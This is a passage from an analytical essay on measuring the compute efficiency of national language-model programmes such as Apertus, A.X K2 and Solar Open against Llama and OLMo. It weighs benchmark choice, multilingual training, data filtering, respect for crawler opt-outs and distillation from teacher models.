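These factors are only an illustration. Mertens and colleagues fitted the 0.79 slope to MMLU-Pro, which isn't in any of the seven categories. The calculation also doesn't correct for guessing, because most categories mix tests with different numbers of answer options or none. With equal compute, the choice of slope affects only the size of the lead. At the slope for large models, 0.467, Llama's factor rises to 9 for knowledge and more than 900 for coding.

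The last column uses slopes from Meta's own models instead of the borrowed one. Each category's slope comes from the rise in score between Llama 8B and Llama 70B, which took almost nine times the compute. Apertus 70B gets exactly the same average as Llama 8B on instruction following, so the factor there is 9. The factors in this column are probably too low, because the 8B model is version 3.1 and its older post-training makes the slopes too steep.

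If Meta had got a fixed multiple more out of each operation, the factors in each column would agree apart from noise. With the borrowed slope they differ a hundredfold, from 1.8 in Apertus's favour to 57 in Llama's. A minister comparing the two models could therefore get very different answers depending on who picked the tests. Averaging all seven logit gaps gives a factor of 8 in Llama's favour, while averaging only the three categories most favourable to Apertus gives 1.8 and averaging the three least favourable gives 36.

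The factors vary even more between individual benchmarks than between categories. On GSM8K, a school maths test, Llama's lead of 94.8 to 77.6 converts to a factor of about 126. On MathQA, which counts equally towards the mathematics average, Apertus leads by 33.9 to 33.5. The team also ran GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, without worked examples in the prompt. Llama led there by 84.0 to 74.6, a factor of about 5. The two GSM8K factors differ this much on nearly the same questions partly because the logit magnifies differences near the top of the scale.

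The size of the gap depends heavily on how the models answer. In nine of the capability tests, a model's answer is the listed option to which it assigns the highest probability, and Llama's factor never exceeds about 5. In another 20 tests, the models write out their answers, often after some reasoning, and the factor exceeds 5 in all but two. Llama's advantage seems to lie largely in working through a problem and presenting the result, skills that post-training strongly affects.

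The probability format may also understate what some chatbots can do. The commonsense category is a single test, HellaSwag, in English and in translation. Google's Gemma 3 27B scores 54.9 on the English version, while Italy's Minerva 7B scores 63.3, although Gemma is far ahead in nearly every other category. More compute doesn't reliably raise the score either, since Llama 8B beats Llama 70B on the same version. Apertus's win on commonsense is therefore weak evidence.

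The Apertus team also wrote a test about Switzerland, with questions on geography, history, politics and insurance in five languages. Llama scores higher on that test too, by 74.3 to 67.2. Apertus is better than Llama at translating between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, in both directions and for all six written varieties of Romansh. A single efficiency number would not show that result, which may matter more to a Swiss ministry than several points on a coding test.

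### Before post-training

The paper's appendix has scores for the base models, which help to show when the gap opened up:

| Base-model test | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language understanding, average of six tests | 65.8 | 65.4 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Factual knowledge, average of seven tests | 56.9 | 53.2 | 58.9 | 66.7 |
| MMLU alone | 61.6 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 75.9 |
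| Swiss knowledge alone | 62.1 | 58.5 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

Apertus 70B and Llama 70B look equal on language understanding, but Llama's score on HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, is suspect. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report 56.5 for Llama 70B but 60.0 for the smaller Llama 8B. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, tested the same two base models with different prompts and got 87.6 for the 70B and 81.6 for the 8B. Without HellaSwag, Llama 70B leads Apertus 70B by about one point.

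Llama's lead in factual knowledge is larger and converts to a factor of 2.7. MMLU has four options per question, which allows a proper correction for guessing. The factor on MMLU is 5.8 for the base models and 36 for the finished chatbots. Measured in logits, about half of the final MMLU gap was already present after pretraining. This split is approximate because only the chatbots could reason in writing before they answered.

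The results for the 8B models are harder to explain by a general lack of skill. Apertus 8B and Llama 8B also had equal compute, but Apertus leads on factual knowledge by a factor of about 1.6. It is slightly behind on MMLU and ahead on five of the other six tests. Apertus had far more non-English text in its training data, which helps on the multilingual tests, but that was true at both sizes, so it can't explain why Apertus leads at 8B and Llama leads at the other size.

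Something seems to have gone wrong with the larger Swiss model in particular. It used almost nine times the compute of the smaller one but gained only two points on factual knowledge, while Llama gained 13.5. It even scored lower than the smaller model on Swiss knowledge. The team suspects that it set the 70B model's learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, too low. Choosing a good learning rate for a large run might be a good example of tacit know-how. But this was one setting in one run, and the team might get it right next time.

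The paper has no base-model scores for coding or mathematics, so nobody can divide the largest factors in the same way. Some of the coding gap may come from pretraining, since 17% of Meta's pretraining tokens were code and another 25% were mathematics and reasoning. But post-training can also make a large difference, as Meta's own releases show. Walsh and colleagues list the same training compute for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, are 56.2 and 71.8. At the 0.79 slope, that gain is equivalent to a sevenfold increase in compute efficiency in less than five months, which is nearly as large as Meta's whole mathematics lead over Apertus. The two research teams' MATH scores shouldn't be mixed, though, because Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a different set-up and measured Llama 3.3 at only 60.3.

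Apertus also did not go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage of post-training that uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems or code that must pass tests. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models they tested had undergone further reinforcement learning of this kind, and they list it as future work. The method was public by then, so its absence is better evidence of the project's priorities and timetable than of secret know-how at other labs.

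This only partly explains the gap with Llama. Meta's paper describes fairly simple post-training for Llama 3.1. Meta fine-tuned the model on example answers, sampled several answers to a prompt and kept the best, and then trained on pairs of better and worse answers. It chose these methods over more complex reinforcement learning because they were more stable and easier to scale. The paper came out before Llama 3.3, whose post-training may have differed.

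Meta had an advantage that the compute count leaves out. It used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models during post-training, and training that large model took six times as much compute as training the 70B. The Swiss team had no such model of its own. It is therefore fair to say that the two base models used equal compute, but less fair to say so of the two chatbots.

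### What the release dates change

The licence on the model page, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024), gives Llama 3.3's release date as 6 December 2024. Hernández-Cano and colleagues released Apertus nine months later, in September 2025. Adjusting for shared algorithmic progress therefore makes the Swiss team look less efficient.

If shared progress multiplies efficiency by 3.5 a year, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.6 in nine months. Adjusting for this increases Llama's lead from a factor of 3.7 to about 9 on knowledge and from 57 to about 145 on coding. Llama also leads by a factor of 1.4 on commonsense, the one category Apertus had won. At the 60-fold annual rate that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reported, Llama's lead on knowledge would be a factor of about 80. But the regression that gave the 3.5-fold average found no shared progress after mid-2024, in which case the factors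 need no adjustment.

The gap between the base models' release dates is longer, because Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024. Fourteen months at 3.5-fold a year gives a factor of 4.3. That raises Llama's lead on factual knowledge from 2.7 to about 11 at 70 billion parameters and turns Apertus's lead at 8 billion into a deficit of about 2.8. Relative to Llama, the larger Apertus model still does about four times worse than the smaller one.

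Release dates are only a rough guide to what each team knew when it trained. Meta's data ran to the end of 2023. The Swiss team applied website owners' opt-outs as they stood in January 2025 and was pretraining by April. The Swiss recipe is about a year newer by these dates too, so the direction of the adjustment is reliable, but its size is uncertain.

### A public recipe with a fifth of the compute

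The extra year also gave the Swiss team access to better public instructions. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the weights, training data, code, recipes and logs of its OLMo models. OLMo 2 32B, released in March 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 6.6 trillion tokens. Walsh and colleagues put its training compute at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to train Apertus or Llama 70B.

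In the Swiss team's own tests, OLMo 2 32B scores 67.2 on knowledge, between Apertus at 61.8 and Llama 3.3 at 71.6. OLMo beats Apertus in five of the seven categories, including reasoning (71.0 to 55.2). Apertus leads on coding (60.0 to 55.4) and cultural knowledge (61.5 to 58.1). Judged by the knowledge scores and allowing for its smaller compute, OLMo is about ten times as efficient as Apertus and 2.6 times as efficient as Llama.

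That comparison makes OLMo look somewhat better than it is. Half of the knowledge average comes from two versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and OLMo does unusually well on it. On MMLU alone, Llama is 1.8 times as efficient as OLMo. On the multilingual version of MMLU, Apertus beats OLMo by 62.7 to 61.3, as expected from a model trained on much more non-English data.

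The base models allow a better comparison between OLMo and Llama, because Walsh and colleagues tested both on MMLU-Pro, the benchmark behind the 0.79 slope, and hadn't used it for any development decisions. OLMo 2 32B scored 46.9 with a fifth of the compute that Llama 3.1 70B used to score 47.1, which makes OLMo nearly five times as efficient. OLMo came out about eight months later, and shared progress at 3.5-fold a year would account for a factor of 2.3, leaving OLMo about twice as efficient. The models were trained on similar numbers of tokens per parameter, 206 for OLMo and 214 for Llama, so the split of compute between parameters and tokens doesn't explain the difference.

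There is little sign that Meta had secret knowledge about pretraining on English text that kept others from matching its 70B model. A non-profit matched it within a year, using much less compute, and published its method.

The Swiss team knew this public work well. About a tenth of Apertus's fine-tuning examples came from data that the Allen Institute assembled for OLMo 2. The team also tested its own architecture and optimiser, the algorithm that updates the parameters, against OLMo 2's by training small models on exactly the text that OLMo 2 had seen in its first 20,000 steps. The Swiss version reached the same loss with 46% fewer tokens at 1 billion parameters and 30% fewer at 7 billion, which makes it 1.9 and 1.4 times as efficient. The test covered only the beginning of training, and the advantage shrank as the models grew, but the Swiss design was clearly no worse than OLMo 2's.

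The Swiss team had a good architecture and five times the compute, but Apertus still scored below OLMo on most of the team's own tests. Undisclosed methods like Meta's can't explain this gap, because OLMo's methods are public. The remaining possible causes are the training data, the 70B model's learning rate and post-training. Some of these reflect deliberate choices. The team wanted to serve more than a thousand languages and excluded data it had no clear right to use, so it couldn't simply copy OLMo's data mix. OLMo's post-training also included reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Apertus's did not.

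Any gap that remains after accounting for those choices is a better candidate for tacit know-how than the gap with Llama, because the rival's methods are all written down. Such know-how would include the judgement needed to set a learning rate at a scale nobody on the team had tried, or to tell from small experiments which data will help a large model. We can't tell from one Swiss 70B model how big the remaining gap is, or whether it exists.

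Meta may still have had something in post-training that outsiders lacked. In the Allen Institute's tests, Llama 3.3 beats OLMo 2 32B on MATH by 71.8 to 49.7. In the Swiss team's tests, it leads OLMo on coding by 85.7 to 55.4, which makes it 20 times as efficient even after allowing for OLMo's smaller compute. OLMo had the reinforcement learning that Apertus lacked and still scored lower than Apertus on coding, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't close the gap. Meta's lead could reflect skilled engineers, more code in the training data or help from the 405-billion-parameter model, and the scores alone can't separate these.

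## Language mix and the language of the test

About 40% of Apertus's training data is in languages other than English, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues identified 1,811 languages in it. Llama 3's non-English share is about 8%. English tests measure little of what the Swiss model learned from that 40%, so part of Llama's lead on those tests comes from the two teams' different choices of language mix.

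### What extra languages cost

The most obvious drawback is fewer English tokens. Apertus trained on roughly 6 trillion non-English tokens and 9 trillion tokens of everything else, including code and mathematics. Llama trained on nearly 14 trillion tokens outside the non-English group.

A model with a given number of parameters can also store only so much, and the vocabulary and grammar of each extra language use some of that capacity. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the curse of multilinguality.

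Some languages also take more compute to train on. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, works from a fixed list of common pieces, and it splits words from poorly covered languages into more of them. Training on a sentence that becomes 40 tokens takes twice as much compute as training on a translation that becomes 20. A language mix reported in tokens therefore overstates these languages' share of the text. If Apertus's non-English text needed 1.5 times as many tokens per sentence as the rest, 40% of the tokens would be only 31% of the text.

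The Swiss team compared four tokenizers, including Llama 3.1's, on the same sentences in 55 languages. It adapted Mistral-Nemo's, which used about as few tokens per word as any of the others and had the most even token counts across languages. The tokenizer therefore probably explains little of the gap with Llama, though it could be slightly less efficient in English, which an average over 55 languages might not show.

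Transfer between languages reduces these losses. A model that learns some chemistry from German text can use it to answer a question in English, and related languages also share words and grammar. The net loss in English performance depends on how much transfer occurs.

### The ATLAS experiments

In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. The training text covered more than 400 languages, and the team measured loss in 48 of them, with a loss that doesn't depend on how the tokenizer splits words. Some models were trained on one language, some on two, and others on a larger mix.

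One group of 120 runs used mixes of 4 to 50 languages, each with an equal share of the tokens. The team combined these with its one- and two-language runs to fit the formula

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the language being tested. The fit gives $\phi = 0.11$, so a model needs more parameters as languages are added. It also gives $\psi = -0.04$, so each language needs slightly less text of its own because the others help.

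To serve four times as many languages without a higher loss in any of them, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the tokens, or 3.84 times the compute. Each language gets 32% less text than before, but the model is 40% larger, so the compute per language hardly changes. The harm from sharing parameters and the gain from transfer almost cancel out. As a first approximation, then, adding other languages worsens a model's English only by taking compute away from it.

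English probably does somewhat worse than this average. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on a single language with models trained on a mix of 420 languages, in which English made up 5% of the tokens. The mix was less efficient for all six languages they plotted, and the penalty was largest for English.

They also trained models with 2 billion parameters on pairs of languages, in equal parts, and counted how many tokens each needed to match a model trained on one language alone. With no transfer or interference, the bilingual model would need exactly twice as many. On average it needed about 2.23 times as many for pairs that share a script and 2.39 times for pairs that don't, so the second language slowed learning of the first by 12 to 20%. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but help is often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much one language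 helped another did almost nothing to predict how much it was helped in return. Larger models suffered less interference, which suggests that the penalty is smaller at 70 billion parameters.

Transfer matters most when a language has little text. In another experiment, the team took a model trained on many languages and continued training it on just one. It performed better than a model trained from scratch on that language for the first 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and worse after that. The dataset has 2.8 trillion tokens of English, which is more than enough to reach this crossover, but only 770 million of Swahili, so a Swahili model would run out of new text long before then.

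### Holding English fixed

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found that adding languages did less harm. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, keeping English at 40% of the data while raising the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When they sampled those languages in proportion to the text available, English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages.

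When Foroutan and colleagues gave small languages a larger share of the training text, English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707. That rise is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, given the two loss exponents from earlier (0.154 and 0.093) and DeepMind's 2022 estimate of about 1.69 for the loss that no training removes. They blame the rise on the poor quality of much small-language text. They work at EPFL, one of the two universities that led Apertus, and several of them helped to build it, so they had a stake in finding that training on many languages does little harm.

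When trained on English and 25 other languages, the model with proportional sampling averaged 50.1% on English benchmarks and the one with flatter sampling averaged 43.2%, although both had seen 40 billion English tokens and their losses were almost identical. Without a correction for guessing, that gap converts to a factor of about 2.2 in compute at the 0.79 slope. The researchers attribute the gap to transfer from large related languages such as German and French, which get more text under proportional sampling. But transfer of that size should have lowered the loss too. Whatever the cause, a team's choice of other languages seems able to change its English scores considerably.

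The researchers tried starting training with English alone, or with four large languages, and adding the rest later, but this didn't reduce interference between languages. The model did better in English only when the schedule gave it more English tokens.

### An adjustment for Apertus

None of these experiments used a model near Apertus's size, so an adjustment requires assumptions. The table gives the factor by which the language mix alone would make Apertus look less efficient than Llama on an English test.

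| Assumption | Factor |
|---|---|
| A non-English token teaches half as much English as an English token, and sharing parameters costs nothing | 1.2 |
| Transfer and the cost of sharing parameters cancel out, so only the other tokens count | 1.5 |
| Non-English tokens teach no English, and Apertus pays the full parameter cost of 50 equally weighted languages | 4 |

The middle estimate is 92% divided by 60%, the shares of each model's data that are not in foreign languages. It is the most plausible of the three because it follows from the near-cancellation in the ATLAS results.

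The high estimate multiplies the same 1.5 by 2.6, which is how much larger a model for 50 languages must be than a model for one. The 2.6 comes from the ATLAS fit, in which the parameters needed grow with the number of languages to the power 0.24. The estimate is pessimistic for Apertus, because most of its data is English, code or mathematics. Counting all 1,811 languages equally would raise the total factor above 9, but ATLAS never tested more than 50 languages in equal shares, and most of Apertus's languages have only a tiny amount of text.

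The separate curves that Longpre and colleagues fitted for English can't replace these assumptions, because the curves clearly don't extend to models the size of Apertus. At that size, they predict that a model trained on 5% English would have a lower English loss than one trained only on English.

The adjustment suits the base models' scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, because the test is in English and base models have had no post-training. Llama 3.1 70B was 5.8 times as efficient as Apertus 70B on this test. Dividing by the middle estimate of 1.5 leaves a factor of 3.8, and the full range of assumptions leaves 1.5 to 4.8. The language mix therefore explains a real part of the gap, but probably not most of it. OLMo 2 32B focuses on English, so the middle estimate for that comparison rises to about 1.7, which reduces OLMo's tenfold advantage on knowledge to about sixfold. Even that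 correction is probably too large, because some of those knowledge tests are multilingual.

### The same models in Korean and English

Testing a national model in its own language reverses the bias. A.X K2, the South Korean model, is a good case because SK Telecom (SKT) published its English and Korean scores next to those of several leading open-weight models. In the first and longest stage of training, 72.7% of the tokens were English and 15.4%, about a trillion, were Korean.

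Of the eight models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scores highest on two hard tests in English, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge in many fields). The Korean tests are KMMLU-Pro (drawn from professional licensing exams), KoBALT (Korean linguistics) and CLIcK (Korean language and culture). The last two columns convert the gaps using a slope of 0.79, without correcting for guessing.

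| Test | A.X K2 | Kimi K2.6 | Factor if compute was equal | Factor after allowing for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 85.6 | 91.1 | 4.9 for Kimi | 1.9 for Kimi |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8 | 35.9 | 3.0 for Kimi | 1.2 for Kimi |
| KMMLU-Pro | 80.5 | 73.4 | 3.2 for A.X | 8 for A.X |
| KoBALT | 73.0 | 66.0 | 2.6 for A.X | 7 for A.X |
| CLIcK | 91.6 | 80.9 | 16 for A.X | 41 for A.X |

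The final column assumes that Kimi K2.6 took as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking, 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.6 times the figure for A.X K2. This is a guess, but the ranking flips between the English and Korean tests with or without it. The Korean engineers look less efficient than Moonshot's on these English tests and several times more efficient on the Korean ones. The factor for CLIcK is inflated because A.X K2 scores so close to 100%.

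The pattern is less clear with other tests or rivals. A.X K2 beats Kimi by 97.1 to 95.4 on AIME 2026, a maths competition in English. DeepSeek-V4 Flash beats A.X K2 on both English tests in the table and on KoBALT, by 75.3 to 73.0, but trails it on the other two Korean tests. SKT chose the tests and ran nearly all of them itself, which is another reason to treat A.X K2's Korean lead as tentative.

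The Korean scores measure more than knowledge of Korean. A.X K1, the previous model, has the same number of active parameters as A.X K2 and trained on more tokens, but it scored 51.0 on KoBALT, 22 points lower. It also scored much lower on the English tests, so better reasoning or post-training probably raised A.X K2's scores in both languages.

A higher score in other languages doesn't always mean higher efficiency, either. Apertus 70B beats OLMo 2 32B on cultural knowledge, but it used so much more compute that OLMo is about three times as efficient on those tests.

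### Translated tests, local tests and weights

The cheaper of the two common ways to test a model in another language is to translate an English test. Every language gets the same questions, so an analyst can check whether a model does worse in Korean than in English, and whether its drop is larger than a rival's. Comparing the drops removes much of the difference in the models' general ability. But a translated American exam still tests knowledge of American law and history, and a bad translation can make a question impossible to answer.

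The other way is to write questions locally or collect them from local exams. INCLUDE, which the Swiss team used, tests regional knowledge in 44 languages. Such tests better match the purpose of a national model, but their difficulty varies from language to language, so a score of 60% in Greek and 70% in Finnish doesn't show that a model is better at Finnish. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that languages are hard to compare unless the test has parallel questions.

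Two models can still be compared on a local test, as long as both answer the same questions. This is usually the comparison a ministry needs. The ministry should also use translated tests to find out whether one model leads because it handles the language better or because it reasons better in general.

The weights used to combine the results can decide the outcome. Hernández-Cano and colleagues count each language in each dataset as one data point in their global average for base models, so a language with a million speakers can count as much as one with a hundred million. That suits a project meant to serve small languages. A ministry buying a chatbot for its civil service might instead weight each language by how often its staff would use it.

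For the Korean comparison, we average the gaps in logits within each language and give Korean a weight of $w$. If the two models had used equal compute, A.X K2 would be more efficient whenever $w$ exceeded 45%. With the assumed compute figures, the threshold falls to 13%. A Korean ministry could easily justify either weight. An American company choosing a model for English-speaking scientists would set $w$ near zero and choose Kimi. The ministry should base the weights on the programme's published purpose and fix them before it sees any scores, because otherwise almost any team can find a weighting that makes it look good.

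### Leading labs are multilingual too

Defenders of the efficiency measure can reply that the leading labs also train on many languages and often beat national models in those models' own languages. If Apertus trailed only because its compute went to other languages, it should lead in those languages.

Apertus trained on about five times as many non-English tokens as Llama, but Llama 3.3 still leads on the cultural tests, including the one about Switzerland. Apertus 70B scores 61.5 on the cultural tests, behind Alibaba's Qwen3-32B at 65.9 and Google's Gemma 3 12B at 63.4, which has about a sixth of Apertus's parameters. Llama's efficiency lead is only about 1.3 times smaller on cultural knowledge than on general knowledge, close to the adjustment estimated above.

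However, the cultural average is an imperfect test of the reply, because it mixes languages and subjects, and one of its four parts, CulturalBench, covers other cultures in English. These scores also come from finished chatbots, so they reflect post-training, where Apertus was weak. Among the 8B base models, Apertus beat Llama on Swiss knowledge, so the extra languages seem to have helped at that size. The 70B model lost on the same test, but that may be due more to its suspected learning-rate problem than to its language mix.

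A leading lab can also do well in a language without devoting much compute to it. Training on English improves a model in many other languages, so a lab that trains a very good English model gets part of its ability in German or Swedish with little extra compute. Foroutan and colleagues held the non-English text fixed at 90 billion tokens and found that they could add English until it made up 60% of the mix without hurting the other languages. A national programme with enough compute could likewise add English without cutting the text in its own language, so it wouldn't have to choose between the two.

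The reply is much weaker for languages that the leading labs barely cover, such as Romansh, which Apertus translates better than Llama does. The Swiss team's benchmarks cover only 94 of the 1,811 languages in the training data. For most of the rest, nobody has measured how well Apertus performs or whether a leading lab's model is better.

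## Data quality, legal limits and outputs borrowed from other models

The compute formula counts every token equally. Training on a page of spam takes as many operations as training on an equally long page of a chemistry textbook, but the spam improves the model's test scores much less. A second copy of the textbook page takes as much compute as the first and teaches the model less. A team that removes spam and duplicates therefore gets a higher score from the same number of FLOP, which raises its efficiency factor.

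### What good selection is worth

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect by changing only the data. They took 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, fixed the training recipe at each of several model sizes, and ran 416 experiments with different training sets. The best filter was a simple classifier trained to tell examples of good text from random web pages, and they kept the 10% of documents it scored highest. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens, changing only the details of the filter raised the MMLU score from 35% to 44%.

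Li and colleagues then trained a 7B model on 2.6 trillion tokens of mostly filtered text. It scored 64% on MMLU, while Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. The data alone doesn't explain that difference in compute. Meta used about 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than 400 for Li and colleagues, and each extra token improves a model less as that ratio grows. Li and colleagues also say their model is weaker at code and maths.

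*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* gives a cleaner figure from a later experiment, in which researchers at Apple trained more than 500 models with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. Training on text that resembled benchmark questions matched the performance of Li's dataset with 2.1 times less compute, and that of lightly filtered web text with 4.7 times less. The ratio of the two suggests that Li's filter reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 2.2. Some of the gain over Li's dataset comes from selecting text to match the test. But when the researchers selected text to match 39 other benchmarks instead, their data still did at least as well as Li's on the original ten.

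A factor of 4.7 is larger than the factor of 3.8 that remained between Apertus 70B and Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU after the allowance for language. But serious developers no longer train on nearly raw web text, so a twofold gap from data selection is more realistic.

The best filter also depends on the compute budget. In the Apple experiments, keeping only the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, but keeping the top 30% worked best at 10²³. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models repeatedly on a pool of 670 million tokens. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of five filtered versions. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that filtering could stop helping at about 10³⁰ FLOP.

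That is around 150,000 times the compute of Apertus, so national programmes still need to filter their English text. If the pattern holds outside English, a language with little text would reach the crossover at much lower compute. A team that copies a strict English filter for a small language could throw away text it needs.

### Skill, money and rules

A national team may have worse data because it selects badly, because it can't afford better text, or because the law or its own principles forbid some of it. Only bad selection is a lack of know-how, but all three lower the score in the same way.

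Money matters less for data selection than one might expect, because small experiments predict large ones quite well. Li and colleagues ranked ten methods using models with 1.4 billion parameters, and the results had a correlation of 0.96 with those at 7 billion. Each of the smaller runs took 240 hours on an H100 chip. A hundred of them would take 24,000 chip-hours, or 0.4% of what Apertus used, so a programme that can afford to train a 70B model can afford to test its data first.

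Obtaining the text can cost much more. Korean accounts for only 0.8% of the indexed web, according to Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Upstage, a start-up in the same South Korean programme as SK Telecom, hand-picked 400 billion tokens of financial, legal and medical text in Korean and English, built software to extract another 400 billion from PDF files, and generated 4.5 trillion with other models. A poorer team could know exactly how to do all this and still be unable to afford it.

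Apertus is a well-documented case of a team giving up training text on principle. Hernández-Cano and colleagues listed the million largest English web domains and the million largest in other languages. They checked the January 2025 version of each reachable site's robots.txt file, where owners state which automated programs may copy their pages. If a site refused AI crawlers, they removed its pages from the whole dataset, including copies that Common Crawl had collected years earlier. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of their multilingual ones.

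Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested how much respecting such opt-outs reduces a model's performance. They trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text and another on the same collection without the opted-out sites. Across ten general tests, the first averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%, a negligible difference. The second model's lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, where it scored five points higher. On the other nine tests it averaged 0.3 points lower, which is also negligible.

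Removing 1,158 news publishers as well changed almost nothing, apparently because other sites republish the news. The model trained without opted-out sites did worse in narrower areas, namely facts from tables and lists and resisting misleading claims. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues put opted-out medical sites back late in training, and medical knowledge improved noticeably. A government with enough money could overcome this legal limit by buying such text from the publishers.

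Both small models scored 32.0% on MMLU, which suggests that opt-outs explain almost none of Llama's remaining lead on that test. But that score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a 70B model can store many more of the rare facts that specialist publishers supply. Several members of Fan's team also worked on Apertus, so they had an interest in finding that complying with opt-outs does little harm to performance. The experiment covered only web pages, so it doesn't show how much a rival gained if it trained on pirated books. Hernández-Cano and colleagues mention allegations that many open-weight models learned from large amounts of illegal material.

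Licences had a larger effect in post-training. The Swiss team fine-tuned an unfinished Apertus 8B on Tulu 3, a public collection from the Allen Institute, after removing examples that overlapped with the tests. The model averaged 0.466 across 13 benchmark scores. When the team also removed data with restrictive or unclear licences, the average fell to 0.435.

| Scores | Before licence filtering | After licence filtering |
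|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with written reasoning | 0.538 | 0.391 |
| MMLU, same format, strict marking | 0.513 | 0.253 |
| Average of the other 11 | 0.455 | 0.456 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.466 | 0.435 |

The whole loss was on MMLU. Under strict marking, which presumably accepts only answers in the required form, the model fell to the level of guessing. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have erased that much of what the model learned from 10 trillion tokens, so the filter probably removed practice at answering this kind of question. The same engineers did the same work both times, yet at the usual slope of 0.79, the drop in the overall average looks like a 1.4-fold loss of efficiency, and the drop in the first row, corrected for guessing, looks like an 18-fold loss.

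This may help explain why Llama's lead over Apertus on MMLU grew so much during post-training, but it isn't conclusive, because the final Apertus chatbots were trained on a different data mixture. The damage was also smaller in other languages, where the average of six multilingual scores fell from 0.474 to 0.456.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can give a team data that it couldn't find or afford to commission. In one form, the student model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that actually comes next. More often, the teacher writes text, such as worked solutions to maths problems, and the student trains on it like any other text. This synthetic data is usually clean and on topic, and it can include steps that human writers skip.

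The teacher's compute and skill help to raise the student's score, but, as with Microsoft's Phi models, the student's FLOP count includes neither.

K2-Think, which *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* calls a flagship sovereign model of the United Arab Emirates, had help of this kind at several stages. In *K2-Think*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public set of reasoning examples. As the name suggests, the examples came from AM-Thinking-v1, a Chinese reasoning model. After this fine-tuning, the model solved 79% of the problems in the AIME 2024 maths competition, and reinforcement learning raised that to 86%.

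The finished system also uses outside models when answering. An outside model writes a plan, K2-Think answers three times, and an outside model picks the best answer. The system averages 68.0% on four sets of competition problems, the highest of the open models in the comparison. Without the outside models, the average calculated from the published component scores is 63.6%, which puts K2-Think fourth, behind GPT-OSS 120B, Nemotron 32B and DeepSeek V3.1.

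The help a model gets during training is harder to subtract. Cheng and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning directly on the Qwen model, without the borrowed examples. The model improved much faster but still finished well below the version trained on those examples.

Solar Open allows a rough calculation because Upstage trained it from scratch and compared it with a similar rival. It has 12 billion active parameters and trained on 19.7 trillion tokens, including 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens from Upstage's own Solar Pro 2 and from open models that Upstage doesn't name. Upstage found that Solar Open caught up with a version of GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on English tests after about 10.7 trillion tokens. The GLM model also has 12 billion active parameters but had trained on 23 trillion tokens, which took about 1.66 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

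| What counts towards Solar Open | Compute when it caught up | More efficient model |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 7.7 × 10²³ | Solar Open, by 2.1 times |
| Plus writing the synthetic text | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Solar Open, by 1.6 times |
| Plus training a teacher like Olmo 3 32B | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | GLM-4.5, by 1.3 times |
| Plus training a teacher like DeepSeek-V3 instead | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | GLM-4.5, by 2.6 times |

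The second row assumes a teacher with 30 billion active parameters and counts all 4.5 trillion tokens against Solar Open, although the model had probably trained on only some of them by then. The teachers in the last two rows are stand-ins. If the compute used to write the tokens is included, any teacher that took more than about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train would reverse the ranking, and that threshold is only slightly more than EuroLLM-22B took. In Korean, Solar Open needed 17.8 trillion tokens to catch up, which gives it a lead of just 1.3 times before any teacher compute is counted.

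Counting a teacher's entire training compute against one student is harsh, since thousands of other teams can use the same open model. The GLM figure also leaves out any teachers that Zhipu used. Leading labs distil too, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, so a fair comparison has to treat both sides alike. For Solar Open's successor, Upstage trained twelve specialist models and distilled them into one. In those cases the developer trained the teachers itself, but a count of the final run still omits that compute.

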